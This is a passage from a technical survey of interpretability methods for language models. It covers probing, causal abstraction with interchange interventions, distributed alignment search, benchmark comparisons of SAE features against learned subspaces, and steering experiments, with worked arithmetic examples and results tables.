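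coefficient's prediction − attribution = s + c − e

The term s arises because the slope across prompts differs from the model's local sensitivity. The term c arises because other parts of the hidden vector vary with the feature, as in the example, or because the intervention also acts at positions the probe does not read. The term e matters for ablation, where the size of the change varies from prompt to prompt and may be related to the model's sensitivity.

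Guo and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE per model, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, completing sentences with names, and subtraction. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. They compared only prompts with the same answer and length, so that the slopes would not simply reflect differences between answers.

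For each task, they steered with the ten features that had the largest coefficients. The attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect in all 380 cases. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large, and 21 to 50 per cent had the wrong sign, depending on the model. But the steps were tiny, typically changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent. A gradient is bound to predict the effects of such small steps well, so this result is more informative about the coefficients than about attribution.

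Larger changes are a better test. This test used features selected by FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that allows for dependence between features. When each feature was raised by its highest observed activation, the attribution had the right sign in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, but differed from the measured effect by more than half the attribution's size in 4 to 24 per cent. When the increase was five times as large, 65 to 74 per cent differed by that much, as one would expect once the model's response is no longer close to linear.

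When ablating a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted its sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the coefficients. The coefficients' range looks worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about three in ten of the selected features were never active at the last token, the only position the probe reads.

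Selecting features by attribution also produced different sets. On new prompts, ablating these sets had larger average effects than ablating sets chosen by coefficient in all four models. Compared with ablating sets chosen by FDFI, the average effects were larger in three models and smaller in Gemma 2 2B.

The two studies are consistent. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that scores explaining a probe poorly indicate what a feature does in GPT-2, and Guo and colleagues found the same of probe coefficients. The attributions that succeeded came from the language model's own gradient, which Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test. The rank correlation of 0.410 for Xie and Al-Moubayed's probe weights is also compatible with the many wrong signs among Guo and colleagues' coefficients, because a correlation of that size allows frequent errors. The probes also differed in purpose, since one was trained to predict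 human labels from many features together and the other to predict the model's output from a single feature.

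## Aligning model features with a hypothesised variable

Attribution can show that a feature inside a model contributed to a prediction, but not what the feature stands for. Researchers who want to match features with a variable such as "the subject is plural" or "carry the one" often start by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the variable from the model's hidden vectors. If its predictions are accurate on new texts, the hidden vectors contain information about the variable.

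A model's hidden vectors may contain information about a variable that the model does not use, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with recurrent networks and an artificial task. The inputs had a property that varied at random and did not help with the task, yet probes recovered it from the networks' hidden vectors with accuracy well above chance.

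A powerful probe can also compute part of the variable itself. If a hidden vector only records the digits 7 and 5, a probe with its own nonlinear layer can learn that they add up to more than 9 and report a carry that the model never computed. High accuracy is therefore not enough to show how a model does its task. A probe can also fail because it is too simple, so low accuracy is not enough to show that a property is absent or unusable. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have sometimes made both inferences. To find out whether the model uses the variable, researchers have to change the hidden vector and see what happens to the output.

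### Causal abstraction and the carry

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than probing. A researcher proposes a few variables that the model might use to solve the task, and a rule for computing each one from the others. This account is an abstraction of the model if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching feature in the model.

Nobody can test every possible change, so researchers test a sample with interchange interventions. They run the model and the account on a source input, copy the feature's value and the variable's value into runs on a base input, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the outputs agree:

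IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ τ(M(b, F ← F(s))) = A(b, V ← V(s)) ]

The sum runs over a set D of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. M(b, F ← F(s)) is the model's output on b when feature F is set to the value it has on s, and A(b, V ← V(s)) is the account's output on b when variable V is set to the value it has on s. The function τ translates the model's output into the account's terms, for example the token "32" into the number 32. The bracket equals 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if not.

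For two-digit addition, the method that schools teach gives an account with three variables:

- The carry is 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.
- The units digit of the answer is the last digit of that sum.
- The tens part of the answer is the sum of the two tens digits, plus the carry.

In the base input "17+25=", the units digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the units digit is 2 and the tens part is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The answer is 42. In the source input "30+47=", the carry is 0. Setting the base's carry to 0 lowers the tens part to 3 and leaves the units digit alone, so the account predicts 32. Since 32 is not the answer to either sum, a model that outputs it after a patch gives good evidence that the patched feature works as a carry. Other features would produce other answers:

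| What the patched feature holds | Value in the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | – | 42 |
| The carry | 0 | 32 |
| The units digit of the answer | 7 | 47 |
| The sum of the units digits | 7 | 37 |
| The sum of the tens digits, before the carry | 7 | 82 |
| The whole answer | 77 | 77 |

Researchers also get the result in the last row if they patch the whole hidden vector at the last token after the model has computed the answer, because everything that determines the output then comes from the source. This shows where the model holds the answer, but the result would be the same whether or not the model had used a carry.

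The test works only if the rival variables predict different outputs for the chosen input pairs. With "10+22=" as the source, the carry, the sum of the units digits and the whole answer all predict 32, so getting that output would not show which of them the feature holds. With "38+46=", the carry is 1 in both inputs and the expected output does not change, so a feature with no effect would pass. If the units digits are random, 45 per cent of sums have a carry, and two random sums have the same carry 50.5 per cent of the time. A feature with no effect would therefore reach an IIA of just over 50 per cent on random pairs.

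### Distributed alignment search

Early applications of causal abstraction matched each variable with its own set of neurons and searched through the possible matches. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed with a tiny network how this can miss a variable that is there. The network takes two inputs that are 0 or 1 and computes whether both are 1:

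h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

If h₁ stands for the first input, patching it from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should make the output true. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so their sum is 1.54, which is too small to make the output true. The network only rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden vector back makes its first coordinate exactly x₁. Patching that coordinate gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true".

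Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns such a rotation. A common version works as follows:

1. Choose a site, meaning a layer and a token position, and a number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Set up a matrix R with k orthonormal columns, which are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another.
3. Run the model on a base input and a source input, and replace the base's hidden vector with h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).
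4. Let the model finish its computation. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the account's predicted output more probable, and repeat this over many pairs. The model's own weights stay frozen.
5. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

For example, let R be the single direction (0.6, 0.8), with h_base = (1, 2) and h_source = (3, 1). The dot products with R are 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 for the base and 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 for the source. The difference is 0.4, so

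h′ = (1, 2) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 2.32)

The new vector has the source's value of 2.6 along R and keeps the base's value of −0.4 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). If R holds the carry, the patch changes the carry without changing the rest of the sum. Patching the first neuron instead would give (3, 2). Its value along R is 3.4, which matches neither input.

In this example, the rotation is the alignment map. It maps (1, 2) to (2.2, −0.4), the patch changes this to (2.6, −0.4), and rotating back gives (1.24, 2.32). Any invertible function could serve as the alignment map, but nonlinear functions raise additional problems.

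### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two tasks. In the first, a small network received four random vectors w, x, y and z and had to decide whether w = x and y = z were both true or both false. The account being tested had one variable for each equality. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The best match with sets of neurons in that layer reached 0.60 in a search and 0.73 when it started from the learned rotation. An account whose variable was the identity of the first vector did no better there than chance, about 0.5.

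In the second task, BERT had to judge whether one sentence implied another when they differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The account had one variable for whether the sentences contained a negation and one for whether the first word implied the second. In layer 9, DAS again reached 1.00, and no set of neurons got above 0.56.

A second search within the learned subspaces gave different results for the two tasks. The subspace for w = x did not contain the identity of w, so the small network seems to represent the equality itself. BERT's subspace for "the first word implies the second" split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. It therefore stored the two words rather than the relation, which later layers could work out from them. Similarly, a feature that passes the test for a carry could be a copy of the two units digits that the model uses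 only to compute the tens digit.

These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they are probably too high. As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. The IIA stayed at chance for small networks but rose when the hidden vector was orders of magnitude longer than the input. A large enough network apparently contains random structure that the search can exploit.

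### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

DAS needs a separate search for each subspace size k a researcher wants to try. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaced these searches with Boundless DAS, which learns the size as well as the subspace. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy. During training, the weights move towards 0 or 1, and the coordinates with a weight of 1 form the subspace. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the hidden vector.

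Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say "Yes" if the amount was in the range and "No" otherwise. It was right 85 per cent of the time. They compared four accounts of how Alpaca might do the task, each of which would solve it perfectly. The last column gives the approximate IIA with a random rotation.

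| Variables in the account | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The same, and is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first score can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because a patch sometimes corrects a mistake. Random rotations achieve most of the midpoint account's 0.70 without any alignment, so that score is weaker support for the account than it might seem without this comparison.

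Wu and colleagues tested whether the alignments had only fitted their training prompts by keeping the learned rotation and changing the task. A rotation trained on prices from $5.49 to $8.49 reached 0.95 on prices from $2.51 to $5.51. The account with both limits still reached 0.83 both when unrelated text preceded the instruction and when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The last result suggests that the variables are separate from the words Alpaca uses to answer.

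A version of the model with random weights shows why such tests are necessary. It could not do the task, but Boundless DAS found alignments in its first layer with an IIA of up to 69 per cent, slightly above the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer. The score fell to zero on every changed version of the task.

This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with the limits, and evidence against the two rival accounts. Wu and colleagues caution that even an IIA of 100 per cent would not make an account the only correct one. They add that a failed search does not prove that a variable is missing, since the model may represent it in a nonlinear way or researchers may not have thought of the right account.

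### Months, weekdays and base-10 addition

A recent application concerns questions like "What month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so a model could answer by moving six steps around it. It could instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the second method.

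They first used DAS to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. For example, with "two months after April" as the base and "six months after October" as the source, the answer without a patch is June. This pair separates all three variables because patching each one should give a different answer: December for the starting month, October for the number, and April for the result.

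Feucht and colleagues did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Each task had 3,584 training pairs and 512 test pairs, all from prompts the model answers correctly. The subspaces had at most 16 of 4,096 dimensions. The table shows test IIA in layer 18, measured just before the MLP for the two inputs and just after it for the result.

| Task | Starting value | Number to add | Result |
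|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

They chose the number of dimensions using these same test scores, so the figures are slightly too favourable. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, so this MLP probably combines the two inputs. For ordinary addition, the two numbers were already hard to separate before the MLP.

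Patching whole hidden vectors could not have isolated all three variables. Patching the last token's vector at layer 15 changed the number of days to add without changing the starting day in 81 per cent of weekday pairs. But the starting day reaches the last token only after the number does, so patching the whole vector there cannot change the starting day without also changing the number. DAS could separate the two because they occupy different directions.

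High scores for these three variables fit both the circle account and the sum account, because both contain all three. The accounts differ on whether the model ever computes the number 14. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between tasks. If the model computes the sum, patching the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should give February, and patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give 14. The second patch gave the right sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as correct. Month prompts with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers after the patch, although both have the answer March and so the same position on a circle of twelve months.

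The patches also helped to explain errors. Llama often fails at "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30 (10 + 20). In 63 per cent of the months questions it got wrong, the patch still produced the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP's neurons. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero lowered it only to 86 per cent. The neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10. The group with interval 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones, the group with interval 10 distinguishes sums by their last digit, and together the groups identify the sum.

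The model does represent the months in a circle, and probes can find it at the position of the month's name. At the last token, however, probes could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. A researcher who had used only probes might have concluded that the model calculates on the circle.

The results for weekdays are less convincing. The patches between addition and weekdays matched the account only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, and Feucht and colleagues chose this numbering after seeing the results. They admit they do not understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

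### What an IIA of 70 per cent means

Most alignments are imperfect, and the same IIA can arise in very different ways. An IIA of about 0.7 could mean that patches fail in 30 per cent of cases, with no pattern. It could also mean that the inputs fall into two groups, and patches always work within each group but never between them. If the groups contain 80 and 20 per cent of the inputs, the IIA is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The account is then missing the variable that distinguishes the groups.

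In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 Small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model first computes X + Y was partly accurate, as were several others.

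An account whose only variable is the total had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this account trivial because it is always right and explains nothing about how the model adds. They propose combining several accounts and assigning each input to one of them, using the trivial account only when no other fits. The combined hypothesis's strength is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial account, and its faithfulness is measured by its IIA. If 250 of the 1,000 possible sums are assigned to the trivial account, the strength is 0.75.

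To assign inputs to accounts, they patch between every pair of inputs and record for each account whether the patches work. For each account, they then build up the largest group of inputs whose average IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the largest of these groups and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. On a task with 64 logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)", single accounts covered at most about half of the inputs at an IIA of 100 per cent. One combination of two accounts covered 75 per cent, and another covered 88 per cent. At an IIA of 80 per cent, single accounts covered all the inputs.

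Some of this gain is expected, because a combination of two accounts can fit the data in more ways than either alone. The procedure also uses the same patches to assign inputs to the two accounts and to compute the score. A combined hypothesis is more credible if the division between inputs has a clear meaning and holds for new inputs.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) connect two inputs in a graph if patching between them works in both directions. They then search for groups, or buckets, in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict an input's bucket from either human-written labels or SAE features, and test it on other inputs.

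Their first example is a version of GPT-2 Small trained to compute "(A and B) or C". At one site in layer 7, a feature that they aligned with the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The method split the inputs by whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer is the same as C, so a feature that holds only C can be mistaken for the answer. This explanation fits the score, since a perfect copy of C would get an IIA of 0.81 if A, B and C are each true half of the time. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is, so success on those inputs is not evidence about the feature. Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the account as a variable and repeated the procedure, which also separated A from B.

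In the second example, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a given container. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and looks up the name there. Only 24 per cent of pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in between. IIA was 90 per cent among inputs that a classifier selected by position, and 98 per cent among those it selected using SAE features. Earlier work had found by hand that the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, so this example is a useful check that the method finds a real division.

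In the third example, Li and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B to hold the language that people speak in a city, but its IIA on test pairs was only 14.3 per cent. The method found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. But patching the language from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so a patch that did nothing would also score well. As with two sums that share a carry, the high IIA on these pairs shows that the patch does no damage but doesn't show that the subspace holds the language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace fails to represent language in general.

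## Sparse autoencoder features compared with trained alignments

DAS starts with a variable, such as the carry, and searches for a subspace that behaves like it. An SAE's dictionary is learned from the model's hidden vectors alone, without a chosen variable, and researchers match its features with a variable in a separate step afterwards. They can label each feature from the texts on which it is most active, or learn a mask that selects features by the effect of patching them.

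### Labels from the most active texts

To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of texts, pick out the passages where the feature's value is highest, and ask another language model what those passages have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of these labels.

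The most widely used score for a label measures how well the label predicts the feature's values. A language model reads the label and a new text, then guesses the feature's value at every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true values. On "The keys next to the counter", a feature with the values (0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the label "plural nouns" might get the guesses (0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0), for a correlation of 1. Scores for neurons are usually much lower. When Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf write that a high score may come from the guessing model's own skill at spotting patterns. Labels also tend to be too general, and they change with the prompt and the model that writes them.

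The score measures only how well the label describes the inputs that activate the feature, so a label could score perfectly even if the feature had no effect on the choice between "are" and "is".

### Masks over features

A mask gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the source input's value to copy into the run on the base input:

z′ = (1 − m) × z_base + m × z_source

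The multiplication is separate for each feature. Training adjusts the weights m so that the output predicted by the hypothesised account becomes more probable, and gradually pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The model and the features stay frozen. With SAE features, the patched hidden vector is

h′ = h_base + W_d (z′ − z_base)

which keeps whatever part of the base's hidden vector the SAE failed to reconstruct. If that part holds some of the variable, no mask can replace it.

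A mask can only select from a fixed set of features, whereas DAS constructs its own. In the earlier example, the hidden vectors were (1, 2) for the base and (3, 1) for the source, and the variable lay along the direction (0.6, 0.8). DAS produced (1.24, 2.32), which has the source's value of 2.6 along that direction and leaves the rest of the base vector unchanged. A mask over the two entries can produce only (1, 2), (3, 2), (1, 1) or (3, 1). Only (3, 1) has the value 2.6 along the direction, but it is the whole source vector, so everything else is copied too. A mask over SAE features would succeed if the dictionary happened to contain (0.6, 0.8).

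The set of selected features can be very large. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used masks to find the SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that hold a city's country. Depending on the type of SAE, the mask selected 2,828, 3,654 or 12,900 of about 65,000 features. Only 41 to 60 per cent of these were active in at least eight contexts. A feature that is inactive on both inputs has no effect whatever its weight, so some selected features probably play no part in the result. Thousands of feature labels are also too many to read as an explanation of one variable.

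### MIB's causal variable track

*MIB* has one track for comparing circuits and another for matching features with causal variables. For the second track, Mueller and colleagues used two-digit addition, facts about cities, sentences to complete with the right name, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They kept only examples that the model answered correctly.

In this account of the multiple-choice tasks, the model first finds the position of the correct option, from 1 to 4, and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question has options lettered A to D, and D is correct. The source question has options lettered P to S, and the second one, Q, is correct. The model should answer B if the patched feature holds the position, and Q if it holds the letter.

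The comparison covers five ways of choosing what to patch:

- the whole hidden vector;
- a mask over its entries;
- a mask over its principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which hidden vectors vary most;
- a mask over the features of publicly available SAEs;
- a subspace learned by DAS.

DAS used 16 dimensions for the position and for the carry, half of the hidden vector for the answer letter, and an eighth of it for facts about cities. Each method was tested at a few token positions in every layer, and the best result was taken as that layer's score. The tables below give the average IIA over all layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. The first table covers addition and easy science questions from the ARC dataset.

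| Method | ARC position, Gemma 2 2B | ARC position, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC letter, Gemma | ARC letter, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 88 (94) | 88 (99) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Masked entries | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 82 (99) | 85 (100) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 78 (98) | 84 (100) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
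| Masked SAE features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 70 (89) | 74 (94) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 63 (100) | 68 (100) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

The best-layer scores for the answer letter are not very informative. In the last layer, the hidden vector at the last token determines the output, so patching all of it always produces the source's letter. A mask can get the same result by selecting every entry, but DAS can copy only half of the dimensions, which is probably why it scores lower in these columns. The SAE features may also score lower, at 89 and 94, because selecting every feature still leaves the base's reconstruction error in place.

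No method found convincing evidence of a carry variable. Half of the addition pairs were random, and the other half differed in the carry but not in the tens digits, such as 17+75 and 11+71. A patch with no effect would score about 25 per cent on this mixture, so DAS had a real effect on Llama, where it reached 65 per cent, but the match was far from reliable. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results no better than chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may not represent it in a linear subspace. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama adds using neurons that respond to the whole sum at regular intervals, which would fit the first explanation.

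The other multiple-choice task asks for an object's colour, which the prompt has just stated. This task also includes Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which had no SAE results.

| Method | Position, Gemma | Position, Llama | Position, Qwen | Letter, Gemma | Letter, Llama | Letter, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) |
| Masked entries | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) | 84 (99) | 86 (100) | 46 (94) |
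| Masked principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) | 57 (96) | 65 (99) | 22 (76) |
| Masked SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – | 73 (90) | 80 (99) | – |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) |

This task has only about 100 training questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this was too few to compute good principal components, which would explain the low average scores of the principal components. DAS did best even though it learned far more parameters than a mask over entries does, so a shortage of data does not always favour the simpler method.

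For the name sentences, the account predicts the size of GPT-2 Small's logit difference from the position and identity of the repeated name. DAS had mean squared errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.22 and 2.35 for masked entries. Masking, which doesn't learn new directions, therefore did almost as well as DAS for position but not for identity.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

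Changing one variable through an alignment should also leave other variables unchanged. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for this requirement. A model that has read "Paris" can name the city's country, continent and language. If a feature holds only the country, patching it from "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The paper compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B. DAS did best when its training objective covered several attributes at once, so that it learned to change one and preserve the others.

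*MIB* includes a version of this test in which half the prompts ask about the patched attribute and half ask about a different one.

| Method | Continent, Gemma | Country, Gemma | Language, Gemma | Continent, Llama | Country, Llama | Language, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Masked entries | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
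| Masked principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Masked SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

A patch that does nothing scores about 50 per cent on this benchmark, because it is right whenever the answer should stay the same. Patching the whole vector scores little better, because it changes every attribute together. DAS's average of 58 per cent for country in Llama is therefore weak. If DAS preserved the answer in every case where it should have, it changed the answer correctly in only 16 per cent of the cases that required a change. Under the same assumption, its 63 per cent for language would mean a success rate of 26 per cent on those cases. This makes the benchmark score easier to reconcile with the very low IIA that Li and colleagues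 found for language in the same model.

*MIB* uses IIA to score 18 combinations of variable and model. DAS has the highest average score in 17 of them. Its best-layer score is the highest in 11, tied for highest in two, and lower than another method's in five. In four of those five, the variable is the answer letter.

Masked SAE features have a lower average than masked entries in all 16 combinations that include both. At the best layer, they score higher in three of the 16, each time by one percentage point. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons as a unit for this purpose. Their results do not generally support their further claim that SAE features are the weakest choice apart from the whole vector, since SAE features have higher averages than principal components for all six city variables.

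The "neurons" in this comparison are entries of the hidden vector. *MIB* did not test the MLP's internal neurons, which performed very well in Arora and colleagues' circuits and might do better than the masked hidden-vector entries in these tables.

### Is the comparison fair?

DAS does better, which is unsurprising because it alone learns its directions from pairs of inputs with known answers. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and treat DAS's results as a target for methods that find features without supervision.

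The comparison is fair for someone who already has a variable and wants to locate it, because the same training pairs are available for every method. It is less fair as a test of whether SAEs have found the units that a model uses, because DAS can fit many more numbers to the task. For the carry in Llama, DAS learns 16 directions of 4,096 numbers each, while a mask over entries learns one weight for each of 4,096 entries. Testing on new pairs reduces the risk that DAS has memorised its training pairs, but DAS still has the advantage of being able to choose any direction.

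The comparison between masks is better evidence about SAEs, because all the masks learn from the same pairs. An SAE that had isolated the variable in a few features should make it easier to learn a good mask than the raw entries do, and it did not. However, the SAE's reconstruction error puts it at a disadvantage that entries and principal components do not have. Mueller and colleagues also did not search exhaustively for the best training settings, so small differences between masks may not be reliable. Neither problem seems large enough to explain gaps like 55 against 69 per cent for the ARC position in Llama, although no experiment in the benchmark separates the effect of the reconstruction error from that of poor features.

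A variable may exist only in some layers, because the model computes it late or stops using it, and a correct method should then fail in the others. The averages over layers are therefore not success rates for a single alignment. They are higher for methods that find the variable in many layers, while the score at the best layer shows whether a method can find it at all.

### The 2025 shared task

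A workshop competition later invited other researchers to improve on these results. Only one team entered the causal variable track, and it submitted two methods that both extend DAS (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

One method puts a small neural network into the step that mixes the features of the base and source inputs. If x stands for the features, the network computes

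u = GeLU(W_u x), x̂ = tanh(W_d u)

where W_u and W_d are learned matrices and GeLU and tanh are nonlinear functions. The idea is to let the search combine parts of the hidden vector whose information does not lie along separate directions. The other method, which the organisers call orthogonal, leaves out the network and keeps only tanh.

| Variable and model | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with network |
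|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Colour question position, Llama | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Colour question letter, Llama | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Colour question position, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Colour question letter, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
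| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

Gains were largest for facts about cities, averaging 9 to 12 percentage points. The simpler method achieved nearly all of that gain, so the extra network added little. Neither method produced results for Gemma, the ARC questions or the name sentences. Mueller and colleagues had hoped that a nonlinear approach might help with the carry, but tanh made no difference there, and the version with a network has no result.

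Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough map can find almost any variable, including one the model does not have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found, for example, that differences between layers on the equality task appeared with linear maps but disappeared with nonlinear ones. This concern may apply less to the version with a network, because it uses the network only in training. If the tested alignment is an ordinary subspace, the gain came from a better search. The organisers still ask for further checks that the model uses what these methods find. Nobody has yet repeated the result independently, as there was only one team in the track.

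### Labels compared with effects

Many people choose SAE features by their labels and check them by steering at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (May 2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength, steered with several features at once, and compared the results with those from random directions that distorted the hidden vector by the same amount. They used small chat versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

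One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, strengthening the feature should have preserved or increased such disclaimers. The table shows how often the disclaimers appeared in 96 answers to questions about the model's identity.

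| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At a steering strength of +500, about a third of the typical length of the hidden vector, the model began to talk about being deep in contemplation. But only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repetitive wording, compared with 89 without steering. Some of the change may therefore come from the text breaking down rather than from a second meaning of the feature. The usual automatic check for broken text missed the repetition and reported no failures at this strength.

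A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a more fluent example. When the researchers weakened it, disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent of answers, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Almost 90 per cent of these answers were intact. The drop in disclaimers fits the feature's label, since weakening a disclaimer feature should reduce them, but the label does not cover the "we" voice. The researchers also screened the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen and found no other switch in style that left the text coherent. This does not show that such switches are rare, because steering usually damaged the text before the style changed.

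The experiment with several features shows another limit of testing features one at a time. Three features in Qwen seemed to control a similar philosophical style. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled some of them with meaningless codes. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, and in 6 of 2,400 answers for random directions with the same overall distortion. None of the 360 answers produced with five other sets of three features contained them. The three features may partly replace one another, like the two words in the function p, so removing only one would understate their combined effect.

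### Recovered features that never activate

On real models, nobody knows which features an SAE should find. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) avoided this problem by using a toy model that compresses 32 known features into a hidden vector of eight entries. The model dropped ten of the features and represented the other 22 well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the toy model's hidden vectors and counted a known feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. He then presented each known feature alone and checked whether the matching SAE feature became active.

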